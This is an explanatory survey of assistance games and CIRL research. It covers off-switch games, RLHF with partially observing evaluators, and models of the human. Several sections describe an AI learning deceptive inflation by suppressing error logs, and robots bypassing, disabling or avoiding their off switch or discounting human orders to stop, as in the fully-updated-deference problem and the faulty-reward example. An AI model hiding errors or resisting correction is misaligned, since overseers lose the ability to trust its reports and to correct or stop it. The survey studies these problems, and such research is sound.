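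In the problem of the short-sighted human, the assistant needs information from her, so messages from the assistant alone are not enough. Emmons and colleagues show that a two-way channel solves the problem if it can carry all her private information, which in an assistance game includes her goal. If she could state her goal in full, the assistant would not need to infer it. In practice, a few well-chosen questions may be enough. The example with the two machines needs only one, although Emmons and colleagues note that asking before every decision would be a burden.

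The experiment measures what an assistant gains by hiding products from a human when it can't talk to her. She chooses one of five products, each worth the sum of two attributes, which are random numbers between 0 and 1. She sees only the first attribute, and the assistant sees the second for some of the products. The assistant can hide products, and she then makes a Boltzmann-rational choice among the rest. The researchers ran 30,000 simulated trials for each setting.

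When the human chose almost at random and the assistant saw the second attribute of two products, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which amounts to choosing for her. When the human was more rational, hiding too many products wasted her knowledge. When the assistant had no private information, each additional hidden product lowered the reward, but hiding products became more beneficial as the assistant knew more.

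The trade-off is easy to calculate for the extreme case of a human who always picks the best product she sees and an assistant that knows the second attribute of all five:

| Products hidden | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.33 |

If the human and the assistant could pool their information, they would average 1.48. Hiding two or three products therefore gains a little over half as much as full communication would. The experiment involved no real people, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

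### Private information and the off switch

Private information also affects whether an assistant should ask before acting. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve the action or switch the robot off. The robot has no reason to bypass the human if she is rational and has all the robot's information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human has all the robot's information.

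In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that is either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code earns the following, and not running it earns 0:

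| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. A human with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from approving, so she switches the assistant off. With version 2.0 she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. The average payoff over all four cases is 1.

Her rule is right for modern code, but she blocks legacy code that would work and approves legacy code that would fail. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The average reward is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, higher than for any other pair of policies. The assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human on legacy code, even though they share the same reward.

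Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait without reducing what the pair earns if its observations add nothing to what the human knows. The assistant never needs to wait if the human's observations add nothing to what it knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant wait less. In a variant of the example with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, and the pair earns 1. When the human sees the whole number, the pair earns 4/3, but the assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking.

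Extra messages can have the same effect. In one game, the assistant makes one of three possible observations. If it can't send any message, it always waits, and the optimal pair earns 7.5. If it can send one of two messages, the pair earns 9.75, but the assistant waits for only two of the three observations. Garber and colleagues show that these two can be made arbitrarily rare without changing the payoffs, so the assistant may hardly ever wait. With three messages, the assistant can report exactly what it saw, the pair earns 10.25, and the assistant can go back to always waiting.

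When the human and the assistant act optimally together, better communication never lowers their reward, but it can make the assistant ask less often. If the payoff leaves out something the human cares about, she then has fewer chances to object. If the human ignores what she could infer from the assistant's decision to wait, giving her more information can also lower the reward. All these results assume a single round, no penalty for asking the human, and a shared payoff. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

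### Feedback from people who see only part of the outcome

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, also learns goals from people. Evaluators compare pairs of outcomes, an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices, and the model learns to maximise that function. The standard algorithm assumes that evaluators see everything relevant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when evaluators miss some of it.

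An evaluator who sees only part of an outcome judges what she believes happened. The algorithm therefore learns how good an outcome looks to her, and the model learns to produce outcomes that look good. Lang and colleagues compare such a model with one that maximises her true reward. They assume that a given outcome always looks the same to her, that the model trained on her feedback is suboptimal, and that the truly best behaviour doesn't look best to her. They prove that the trained model must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In deceptive inflation, she overestimates the trained model's results more than the other model's, and they look better to her. In overjustification, she underestimates the trained model's results less, but their true reward is lower.

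Software installation can produce both problems. If the evaluator doesn't suspect that a clean log may hide a failed installation, a model trained with RLHF learns to suppress error messages. If she is too suspicious of short logs, it learns to print long ones that she would rather not read. In the assistance game with the same kind of installation, the optimal assistant, which planned for the actual outcome and had a correct model of what she could see, switched logging on. An assistant that wrongly assumed she saw every error would interpret her approval of a clean log as a sign that she doesn't mind errors, and would learn the wrong goal for much the same reason as the RLHF model.

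Modelling what the evaluator believes may not be enough to solve this problem. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the model suppressed error messages. The evaluator thinks both cases equally likely and, compared with no installation, values what she sees at 3. Her feedback fits a true value of 3 in both cases, 4 without suppression and 2 with it, or 0 without suppression and 6 with it. Learning the last pair of values would reward the model for hiding errors. More feedback of the same kind can't show which values are correct. Lang and colleagues characterise this remaining ambiguity exactly, and prove that where there is none, small errors in modelling the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in what the algorithm learns about her values.

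They also tested the remedy with a simulated evaluator in four settings where standard RLHF had failed. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs led to the optimal behaviour in three of them. It failed in the fourth because some ambiguity remained, and they attribute one of the three successes to luck, since their theory predicted ambiguity there too.

Nobody can write down an evaluator's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that she thinks in terms of a limited set of features, such as whether the installation worked and whether the model suppressed errors. Her judgement is a sum over these features, each weighted by how much she values it and how strongly she believes it is present. If her beliefs vary enough across the cases she judges to separate the features that can occur, her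 feedback determines the true value of every outcome. In the example above, one more case with a complete log would be enough. If she values a successful installation without suppression at 4, the value with suppression must be 2.

Lang and Forré also show that the designer's model of the human's beliefs doesn't have to be exact. It can use different features if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and if feedback leaves no ambiguity within it. They propose building such models from large pretrained AI systems, but leave testing this to future work. The result restores a guarantee for learning from feedback, but doesn't make a partially observable assistance game easier to solve.

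### Questions for the designer

Before relying on a CIRL result, a designer can list every sensor, log and message in the system, note who sees it and at which step, and then answer these questions:

- Can both players see the same thing at the same time? Showing the user the assistant's log may be cheaper than planning around her not seeing it. A log she reads an hour later is still private to the assistant for that hour.
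- Does the assistant see everything the human does? If she adds the tomatoes while its camera is off, it may take her apparent inaction as evidence that she doesn't want soup.
- Does each player know what the other can see? The assistant needs this to interpret her actions, and she needs it to know when to explain something.
- Does she learn anything about her own goal during the task? If so, the designer can start a new round once she has, or include what she might learn in the model.
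- Which of the assistant's actions change what she sees? The designer can compute the best achievable reward with and without the actions that hide or alter information. If the difference is small, removing them costs little.
- What can the two tell each other, and how long does it take? The designer should count the time spent writing and reading messages as a cost in the reward.
- How often do people change their minds when they see more? The designer can give evaluators the complete record for a random sample of cases they have already judged, and ask them to judge again.

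## Choosing a model of the human

To apply Bayes' rule, the assistant needs the probability of each human action under every possible goal. These probabilities make up its model of the human, which the designer has to choose.

### An expert who ignores the assistant

The simplest model is the lone expert of traditional IRL:

P(a | s, θ) = 1/k if a is one of the k best actions in state s for goal θ, and 0 otherwise.

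Each action the human takes rules out every goal it doesn't serve. Among the remaining goals, it is stronger evidence for those that leave her fewer good options. This is why choosing bread in the cooking game is weak evidence that she wants a sandwich.

This model is fragile because it assigns some actions zero probability. If a cook who wants a sandwich picks up tomatoes by mistake, the assistant permanently rules out sandwiches. If she waits, as she does in the optimal pair, her action has zero probability under both recipes, so the posterior is undefined. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the expert model is not robust to any misspecification, whereas a model that allows for noise is robust to many kinds.

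### A human who makes mistakes

The Boltzmann-rational model gives every action some probability:

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a; θ)).

Bobu and colleagues used this formula with cost in place of reward. Q is the total reward the human can expect if she takes action a in state s with goal θ. Under this model, a mistake makes her true goal seem less likely but doesn't rule it out, and her later actions can correct the error.

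This works for random slips but not for habits. Someone who wants to eat less sugar might still have a biscuit instead of fruit on seven evenings out of ten. Suppose the assistant assumes her preferred snack is worth 1 more to her than the other, and that β = 1. Each biscuit then multiplies the odds that she prefers biscuits by e, and each piece of fruit divides them by e. After ten evenings, the odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1, in favour of the wrong goal. With β = 3, they would be about 160,000 to 1.

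*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) points out that people deviate from rationality in systematic ways, such as loss aversion and inconsistency over time. Other researchers have modelled particular biases and inferred them together with the person's preferences, but for this the designer must know which biases to include.

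### A human who teaches

The Boltzmann formula leaves open what the human expects the assistant to do. If Q is the value of an action when she works alone, she is a noisy version of the expert. If Q includes the assistant's response, she has a reason to teach, because an action that reveals her goal gets her better help. A perfectly rational teacher chooses the best action given how the assistant will interpret it. An assistant that expects this can also learn from the actions she avoids.

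An exact best response is expensive to compute. In the 2016 navigation experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an approximation in which the human picks the path τ that maximises

φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) adds up the features of the locations along the path, so the first term is her reward. The second term penalises paths whose feature totals differ from φ_θ, the totals the robot would expect on average from someone with goal θ. The weight η determines how much reward she gives up to communicate.

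These instructive demonstrations lowered regret and also did better than expert ones on two other measures of how well the robot had learned the reward. Their advantage on both measures was smaller with ten features than with three, which suggests that teaching becomes harder as goals become more complex.

A follow-up experiment varied λ, which plays the role of β in the robot's model of the human. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. At λ = 0, the robot treats her path as unrelated to her goal and learns nothing. When λ is very large, it expects her to take the optimal path, which many goals share, so she has no way to show which goal is hers. A robot that expects some noise is therefore easier to teach, even if the human makes no mistakes.

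Malik and colleagues compared teaching with expert behaviour in the cooking game. With three ingredients, the optimal pair always made the right meal, while a human who acted alone and an assistant that assumed this failed up to half the time. They then simulated humans who made mistakes, using four recipes and averaging over assistants trained with different human models:

| Simulated human | Right meal |
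|---|---|
| Teaches, with or without noise | above 90% |
| Does not teach, rational | about 70% |
| Does not teach, noisy | about 40% |

Noise did little harm to teaching, probably because a teacher's Q-values already account for the reward lost when the robot misunderstands her. A misleading ingredient then has a much lower Q-value than a clear one, so she seldom picks it by accident. A larger test with ten kinds of human behaviour showed the same pattern. In five of the ten, the human was biased towards waiting because she received an extra reward of 0.25 each time she waited.

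These simulations show how much it helps when the human teaches, but not whether real people do teach. To test this, Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, one designed for a human who teaches and the other for a human who acts as an expert. Each person worked with each robot four times, with two, three, four and five possible recipes. The overall difference in success was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and the robot designed for teaching was clearly better only with five recipes, where each robot had just 12 attempts. Ten of the 12 people preferred the robot designed for teaching.

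The researchers told participants which robot was the "student" and which the "observer", so the pilot doesn't show that people teach unprompted. Many did say they behaved similarly with both, and one described choosing ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes quickly. Most participants had a technical background, and with only two moves each, they didn't have to plan far ahead.

### Levels of reasoning

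If the assistant interprets the human's actions as teaching, she can take that into account when she chooses them, and the assistant can take that into account in turn. A hierarchy of levels cuts this regress short. Lazarski and Fisac use four:

- H0 is a human who acts as though alone: P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(βᴴ Q₀(s, a; θ)).
- R1 is a literal assistant. It updates its belief as if the human were H0, then chooses its own action with probability ∝ exp(βᴿ × expected team reward).
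- H2 is a pedagogic human. Her Q₂(s, b, a; θ) is the average team reward over R1's possible responses to a, starting from belief b, and she chooses a with probability ∝ exp(βᴴ Q₂).
- R3 is a pragmatic assistant. It updates its belief as if the human were H2 and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

To keep the calculation short, they value each pair of actions as if both players would know the goal from the next step on.

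In the two-recipe cooking game, R1 infers from H0's behaviour that a sandwich is 60 per cent likely if the human takes bread, and that soup is certain if she takes tomatoes. H2 therefore takes tomatoes if she wants soup. If she wants a sandwich, she takes bread, because the assistant has already opened with meat and more would spoil the meal. R3 assumes the human behaves like H2, so it treats bread as proof that she wants a sandwich.

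The hierarchy fails when the assistant misjudges the human's level. An H0 human who wants soup takes bread a third of the time. When she does, R3 assigns a probability of 100 per cent to her wanting a sandwich. R1 assigns 60 per cent, so it could still revise its estimate in a longer game.

### Agreeing on what actions mean

As with the red and blue buttons, the two-recipe cooking game has several optimal pairs, and each is useful only if the human plays her half. Once the assistant has opened with meat, any of these codes gets the right meal every time if both players use it:

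| | She wants a sandwich | She wants soup |
|---|---|---|
| First code | waits | takes tomatoes |
| Second code | takes bread | takes tomatoes |
| Third code | waits | takes bread |

Bread means a sandwich in the second code and soup in the third. If the human uses the second code and the assistant uses the third, she takes bread to make a sandwich, and the assistant adds tomatoes for soup.

The levels of reasoning offer one way to choose a code, and here they lead to the second one. Lazarski and Fisac compare the result to a Schelling focal point, a solution people settle on without discussion because it stands out, such as meeting at noon. They treat the behaviour of someone working alone as the shared starting point that makes a code stand out. Their argument holds only if real people start from the same point and reason the same number of steps, which Lazarski and Fisac do not test.

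Another solution is for the assistant to commit to a policy first and the human to adapt to it. In an example from *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the assistant can unlock doors in a maze but does not know where the human wants to go. It announces its policy at the start of each episode, which in effect gives her a maze to solve alone. She responds optimally or Boltzmann-rationally, and the assistant uses her route to choose the next maze. In simulations, the assistant learned the reward much better this way than from demonstrations in a single fixed environment.

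This removes the ambiguity about who adapts to whom, but it requires the human to understand the assistant's policy before she acts. The model also assumes that she maximises reward in the current episode, so she would mislead the assistant if she took a detour to teach it something for the next episode.

Designers can also explain the code to people or let them practise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that optimal policy pairs could help train people to be better teachers.

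### When people do not teach

Designers often cannot tell in advance whether people will try to teach the robot. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that it is safer for the robot to assume they are literal. In one of their examples, a robot knows that it may always walk on the pavement and watches a person walk to work out whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human takes either route with equal probability, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is not allowed, both take the pavement.

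Adding payoffs makes the difference measurable. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and a short cut across the grass is worth 3 if grass is allowed and −1 if it isn't. After seeing someone take the pavement, a literal robot still thinks there is a one-in-three chance that grass is allowed. The short cut is then worth 3 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 1/3 on average, so the robot takes it. A pragmatic robot is certain that grass is forbidden and stays off. The average payoffs are:

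| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1 | 0.75 |
| Pedagogic human | 1 | 1.5 |

Milli and Dragan prove that this ranking holds, with ties possible, in every game with a shared payoff:

pedagogic human with pragmatic robot ≥ pedagogic human with literal robot ≥ literal human with literal robot ≥ literal human with pragmatic robot.

The proof takes three steps. The pragmatic robot best-responds to the pedagogic human, so no other robot does better with her. The pedagogic human is defined as best-responding to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as the literal human does. The literal robot best-responds to the literal human, so the pragmatic robot can't do better with that human. The same proof works for any two neighbouring levels of the hierarchy.

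The literal robot therefore has the better worst case, but whether a designer should choose it depends on how many people teach and how much is at stake. In the grass example, the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than a third of people teach.

The stronger evidence against pragmatic robots comes from an experiment. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points, crossing tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own route. The other group knew that another person would learn from their demonstration, and they also earned the points that person scored.

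As the theory predicts, the literal robot inferred the reward function more accurately from people who were trying to teach than the pragmatic robot did from people who were not. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot when both learned from people who were trying to teach, although this difference was not significant. The pragmatic robot did better with simulated humans who followed the teaching model exactly.

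Part of the explanation is that only 70 per cent of the people asked to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. When the researchers simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate, so the participants must also have departed from the model in other ways.

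Lazarski and Fisac defend pragmatic assistants on different grounds. They argue that such an assistant responds more strongly to human actions whether or not its model is accurate, which gives the human more control over the outcome. In the grass example, a person who wants the robot to keep off the grass can get the pragmatic robot to do so just by taking the pavement, but she cannot stop the literal robot, which crosses the grass whichever route she takes.

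Their proofs assume that each goal has its own signal, that signalling does not reduce the reward, and that the human teaches with perfect rationality. They ran tests only in simulations of a block-building task, where a literal assistant with a strong enough prior builds the wrong shape whatever the human does. They did not test real people or a simulated human who does not teach, so the claim that accuracy doesn't matter still rests on an argument about how the assistant responds.

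The two positions are compatible, because Milli and Dragan measure how often the robot is right about what people actually do, while Lazarski and Fisac show what a human could achieve if she knew how the robot would respond. A person who doesn't know this can send a signal by accident. If she doesn't mind the grass but happens to take the pavement, the pragmatic robot avoids the grass unnecessarily. This does little harm if the robot only takes a longer route, but it could do a lot if the robot did something irreversible as a result. The experiment is also limited evidence about assistants, since participants gave a single demonstration to another person and never saw how the robot responded.

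### Learning the model from data

A designer who doesn't trust any of these formulas can fit a model to behaviour by giving people known goals, recording what they do, and choosing the model m that maximises the product of m(aᵢ | sᵢ, θᵢ) over all the recorded actions. Such a model can include habits that nobody thought to write down.

Milli and Dragan tried a simple mixed model, in which a person follows the teaching model with probability α at each step and the literal model otherwise. The best single value for people asked to teach was α = 0.5, which predicted their actions far better than either model alone. But using the mixed model didn't make the pragmatic robot any more accurate at inferring their goals.

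They then prove that a model can predict actions better and still infer goals worse. Their proof uses nine observations, which could come from nine cooks. Three want a sandwich, and two take bread and one takes meat. Six want soup, and two take meat and four take tomatoes. Model A matches these frequencies exactly. Model B wrongly predicts that two thirds of the soup cooks take meat and one third take tomatoes.

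Bread and tomatoes identify the meal under both models, so only the three cooks who took meat matter. Model A considers the two meals equally likely for each of them, which gives their true goals a combined probability of (1/2)³ = 0.125. Model B puts soup at two thirds, which gives (1/3)(2/3)² ≈ 0.148. The less accurate model therefore infers better. (The paper prints an extra factor of 2/3 in the second figure, which would reverse the result.)

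The problem in this example is the prior. Both calculations treat the meals as equally likely, although twice as many cooks wanted soup. With the correct prior, model A also scores 0.148 and model B falls to 0.128. A designer should therefore estimate the prior from the same population as the human model, and test the two together on how well they recover goals. The test should include people whose data did not go into the model, because results can differ widely between individuals even when the average is good.

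People also adapt to the assistant they work with, so a model fitted to recordings made with one assistant may not predict how they behave with another. More recordings with the first assistant can't solve this, so the designer has to collect new data after each substantial change to the assistant.

### Why behaviour cannot reveal both goals and biases

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, without further assumptions, an assistant cannot learn both what a person wants and how she falls short of it by observing her, however long it observes. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all her biases. The assistant sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

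For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, since a planner could produce that policy whatever the reward. The person who eats biscuits on seven evenings out of ten might like biscuits, or she might want to eat less sugar but lack self-control. Even if the assistant knew what she would do in every situation, it could not tell which explanation is right.

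A wrong model of the human can lead to large losses. Suppose the assistant can't tell whether the human's reward function is R or −R, and that the best and worst policies earn M and m under R. A policy that earns v under R falls short of the best by M − v. Under −R it earns −v and the best policy earns −m, so it falls short by v − m. The two shortfalls add up to M − m, the largest possible loss, so the assistant risks at least half of that loss whichever policy it chooses.

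Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Any such program can also produce π, by running the planner on the reward, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π itself. But three absurd explanations come close to this minimum:

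- she wants nothing, and her planner always produces π;
- she wants to do exactly what she does, and plans perfectly;
- she wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always picks the worst option.

An assistant that accepted the first account would have no reason to help the human. The second would lead it to treat her every mistake as a preference, and the third would lead it to work against her. They argue that a sensible account of her goals and biases is more complex than any of these. Reversing both the reward and the planner in that account gives another of about the same complexity. The argument is not fully formal, because complexity is measured by program length, which depends on the programming language, and they assume a "reasonable" one.

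More observation does not help, so the designer must add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which specify what counts as a mistake. All the models above contain some. The CIRL theorems assume that the human plans perfectly. Bobu and colleagues can infer β along with the goal because they assume that she follows the Boltzmann formula and that β is never negative. Asking her what she wants helps only if the assistant assumes something about how honest and accurate her answers are. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that humans share such assumptions.

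### How much a wrong model can matter

No model of the human is exactly right, so a designer needs to know how much error is tolerable. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) characterises exactly how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given threshold. It concludes that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

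The Boltzmann formula shows how this can happen. With β = 1, an assistant that sees someone choose one option over another 99 per cent of the time infers that she values it ln 99 ≈ 4.6 more. If she chooses it 99.99 per cent of the time, the inferred difference is 9.2. The two behaviours are almost identical, but the assistant concludes that the second preference is twice as strong. If she was just paying closer attention in the second case, the assistant would sacrifice too much to satisfy that preference. It would still be right about which option she prefers in each case, so such errors matter most when it has to trade one of her preferences off against another.

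These results describe what can go wrong, but not how often it does with real people. To estimate that, a designer can run the assistant on the same recorded behaviour under several plausible models of the human, for example with β halved and doubled, and with and without teaching. If the assistant takes the same actions under every model, the choice of model matters little for those cases. Where its actions differ, the designer can have it ask the human before acting.

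## Testing whether the assistant accepts correction

Asking the human before acting helps only if the assistant then accepts her answer. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. The best-known claim for CIRL, from *The Off-Switch Game*, is that its assistant will be corrigible, because an assistant that is unsure of the goal can learn from being stopped. This claim depends on conditions that a designer can test.

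### Act, switch off or defer

The robot's action is worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which earns U, switch itself off, which earns 0, or defer to her. Deferring earns U if she lets the action go ahead and 0 if she switches the robot off.

If π(U) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, the robot's incentive to defer is

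Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0).

Δ is the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative, acting or switching off. A rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. By the theorem, Δ is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an assistant that may book an expensive hotel. The assistant estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to its user, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, because the user approves 60 per cent of the time and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. The assistant still asks, but the advantage of asking has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

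### Human error and the effect of learning

The assistant's small gain from deferring can disappear once the human makes mistakes. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and the human gives the wrong answer with probability e. Acting is worth 2p − 1, and deferring is worth p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e. When p is at least 0.5, the assistant defers only if e is below 1 − p. At p = 0.6, it defers if the human is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time. At p = 0.95, the human must be wrong less than 5 per cent of the time.

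Learning moves the assistant along this scale. Suppose it starts at p = 0.5 and each observation is twice as likely if the action is good:

| Observations | p | Value of acting | Value of deferring, e = 10% | Highest error rate tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 6% |

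With a human who errs 10 per cent of the time, the assistant stops deferring after the fourth observation.

The same threshold determines whether the assistant would obey an order that it was free to ignore. At p = 0.95, the assistant's odds that the action is good are 19 to 1. If e is 10 per cent, an order to stop is nine times as likely when the action is bad as when it is good, so the odds fall to 19 to 9. The action is still more likely to be good than bad by the assistant's estimate, so the assistant continues.

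The stakes matter as well. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) derives the value of deferring for any belief and any pattern of human error. This value depends on how likely the action is to be good, its average gain if good and average loss if bad, and how often the human judges each case correctly. The last term of the main theorem has a misprint, but the proof is right. Deferring therefore beats acting when the harm the human prevents exceeds the good she blocks. If the loss from a bad outcome is 10 instead of 1, an assistant with p = 0.95 does better by deferring even if the human errs up to 34 per cent of the time.

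### When the assistant has learned all it can

An assistant that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the human. *The Off-Switch Game* proves that such an assistant defers only to a perfectly rational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result for a human whose judgement is noisy. Deferring to such a human is worth a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, which can't exceed the higher of the two.

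Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have generalised this into an objection they call the problem of fully updated deference. A co-author's comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, summarises the objection. The assistant defers because the human knows more about her goal than it does. Once it has learned everything it can, it no longer has that reason to defer and acts on its best estimate. If the estimate is wrong, her protests no longer correct it. For example, an assistant convinced that she loves vanilla ice cream may interpret her request for chocolate as reluctance to admit to plain tastes.

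An assistant with accurate beliefs should stop asking once acting earns more than deferring. After four observations in the table, acting earns 0.88 and deferring 0.84, so the human is better off if the assistant doesn't wait for her. The case for deferring therefore depends on how often an assistant will be confident and wrong. If it puts p at 0.95 for a class of actions but only half of them are good, it will act and earn 0 on average, when deferring would have earned 0.4.

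A designer could make the assistant less certain than its evidence warrants. At p = 0.95 and e = 10 per cent, making it ask lowers the expected reward by 0.05 per decision if its belief is right and raises it by 0.4 if the true figure is 0.5. Making it ask therefore increases the average reward if the belief is that wrong in more than one case in nine. *The Off-Switch Game* reports simulations in which the robot's reward was highest when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but lowered its reward, and the reduction was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

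The game also leaves out sources of information other than the human. "The Off-Switch Game" warns that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Suppose an action is worth 1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and doing nothing is worth 0. The probability p that the action is good is 0.6, the human errs 10 per cent of the time and a log errs 5 per cent of the time. Following the human's answer then has an expected value of 0.5, and following the log has an expected value of 0.55. Once the assistant has read the log, the human's answer would not change what it does.

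### A fault in the reward model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an assistant can be properly uncertain about the goal and still refuse correction. In its example, the goal θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action earns 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, while a safe action earns 1 in either case. The human recommends an action at each step, and the assistant decides whether to follow it.

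In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate the risky reward as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are larger than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action regardless of what the human recommends or what it learns about θ. Even with the best recommendations, the average reward is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × (−24) = −1.05. A shutdown button does not help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

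Carey then tries several repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard-code the robot to shut down when told to | Works. If she recommends the safe action and then shutdown, the average is 0.9. |
| The same, but the robot can avoid the place where the button works | Fails. The faulty robot takes the detour. |
| Add a large reward for shutting down | The robot shuts down even when it has no fault, and earns nothing for the human. |
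| Pay the robot, on shutdown, what it expected to earn by continuing | Works if the detour costs a little, and fails if it gains a little. |

The last repair is a simple version of utility indifference, an older proposal for making a robot neutral about its off switch. Carey thinks a slight gain from the detour is just as realistic as a slight loss, since the robot might find another use for the button's parts.

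The size of the loss depends on the numbers Carey chose. If only 1 per cent of robots had the fault, the game would be worth about 1.2 on average. But those robots would still ignore the button, and a shutdown button is meant for cases in which something else has failed. In a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, the co-author replies that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and that, to his knowledge, the inventors of CIRL never claimed to have solved corrigibility under such faults. Carey agrees that their theorems hold when the prior and the reward function contain no errors, but objects to relying on them as a substitute for a working button.

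### Several rounds, long plans and the cost of asking

Less drastic changes also remove the guarantee. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* relaxes three assumptions of the off-switch game in turn.

First, the game lasts for many rounds. Suppose there are 100, with two possible actions. The robot proposes the first action, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that this action is bad, but the second might be good, and it can't find out once it is off. It therefore stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the second action in the next. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", fixes this. The human can then reject a proposal without ending the game, so an order to shut down implies that no remaining action is worth trying.

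Second, the human makes mistakes, and she probably makes more when she has to judge a long plan with many branches. A robot that accounts for this has more reason to overrule her. The essay suggests she approve only plans in which the robot asks her about each small step, because she can judge small steps reliably.

This makes the third assumption, that feedback is free, much less realistic. If each question carries a penalty c, the assistant in the example above asks only if e + c is below 1 − p. At p = 0.85 and e = 0.10, it stops asking once the penalty exceeds 0.05. The essay's example is a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up each mug, which few people would want.

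The essay concludes that corrigibility may be a matter of degree, because its robots typically pause or act cautiously and are unlikely to carry out the proposal the human rejected. This is true of the robot that waits for the next round, but not of a robot that discounts the human's order as a mistake, as in the example with odds of 19 to 9.

### Obedience against performance

Overruling a human who makes mistakes can also be useful. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) measures this benefit in a model where the human gives an order each round and the robot either follows it or does something else. The robot's obedience is the probability that it follows the order, and its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it earns over a robot that always obeys.

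"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that a robot with a correct model never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. In the paper's simulations, the robot's advantage over an obedient one grew as it learned, while its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. With a more error-prone human, the advantage ended up larger but took longer to appear.

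These results depend on the robot knowing which features of the world the human cares about. When the robot's model lacked some of them, it obeyed less than it should have and could earn less than a robot that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant extra features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the right model and still earned more than a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards too many features.

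The method of estimating the goal also matters. A robot that ignores its prior and adopts the goal under which a person's orders are most likely will follow the first order if some possible goal makes that order best, provided there is a limit on how strong the inferred preferences can be. It also behaves the same if it misjudges how noisy the person's orders are, because that error rescales the estimated goal without changing which action is best. The robot that is optimal under a correct model has neither property.

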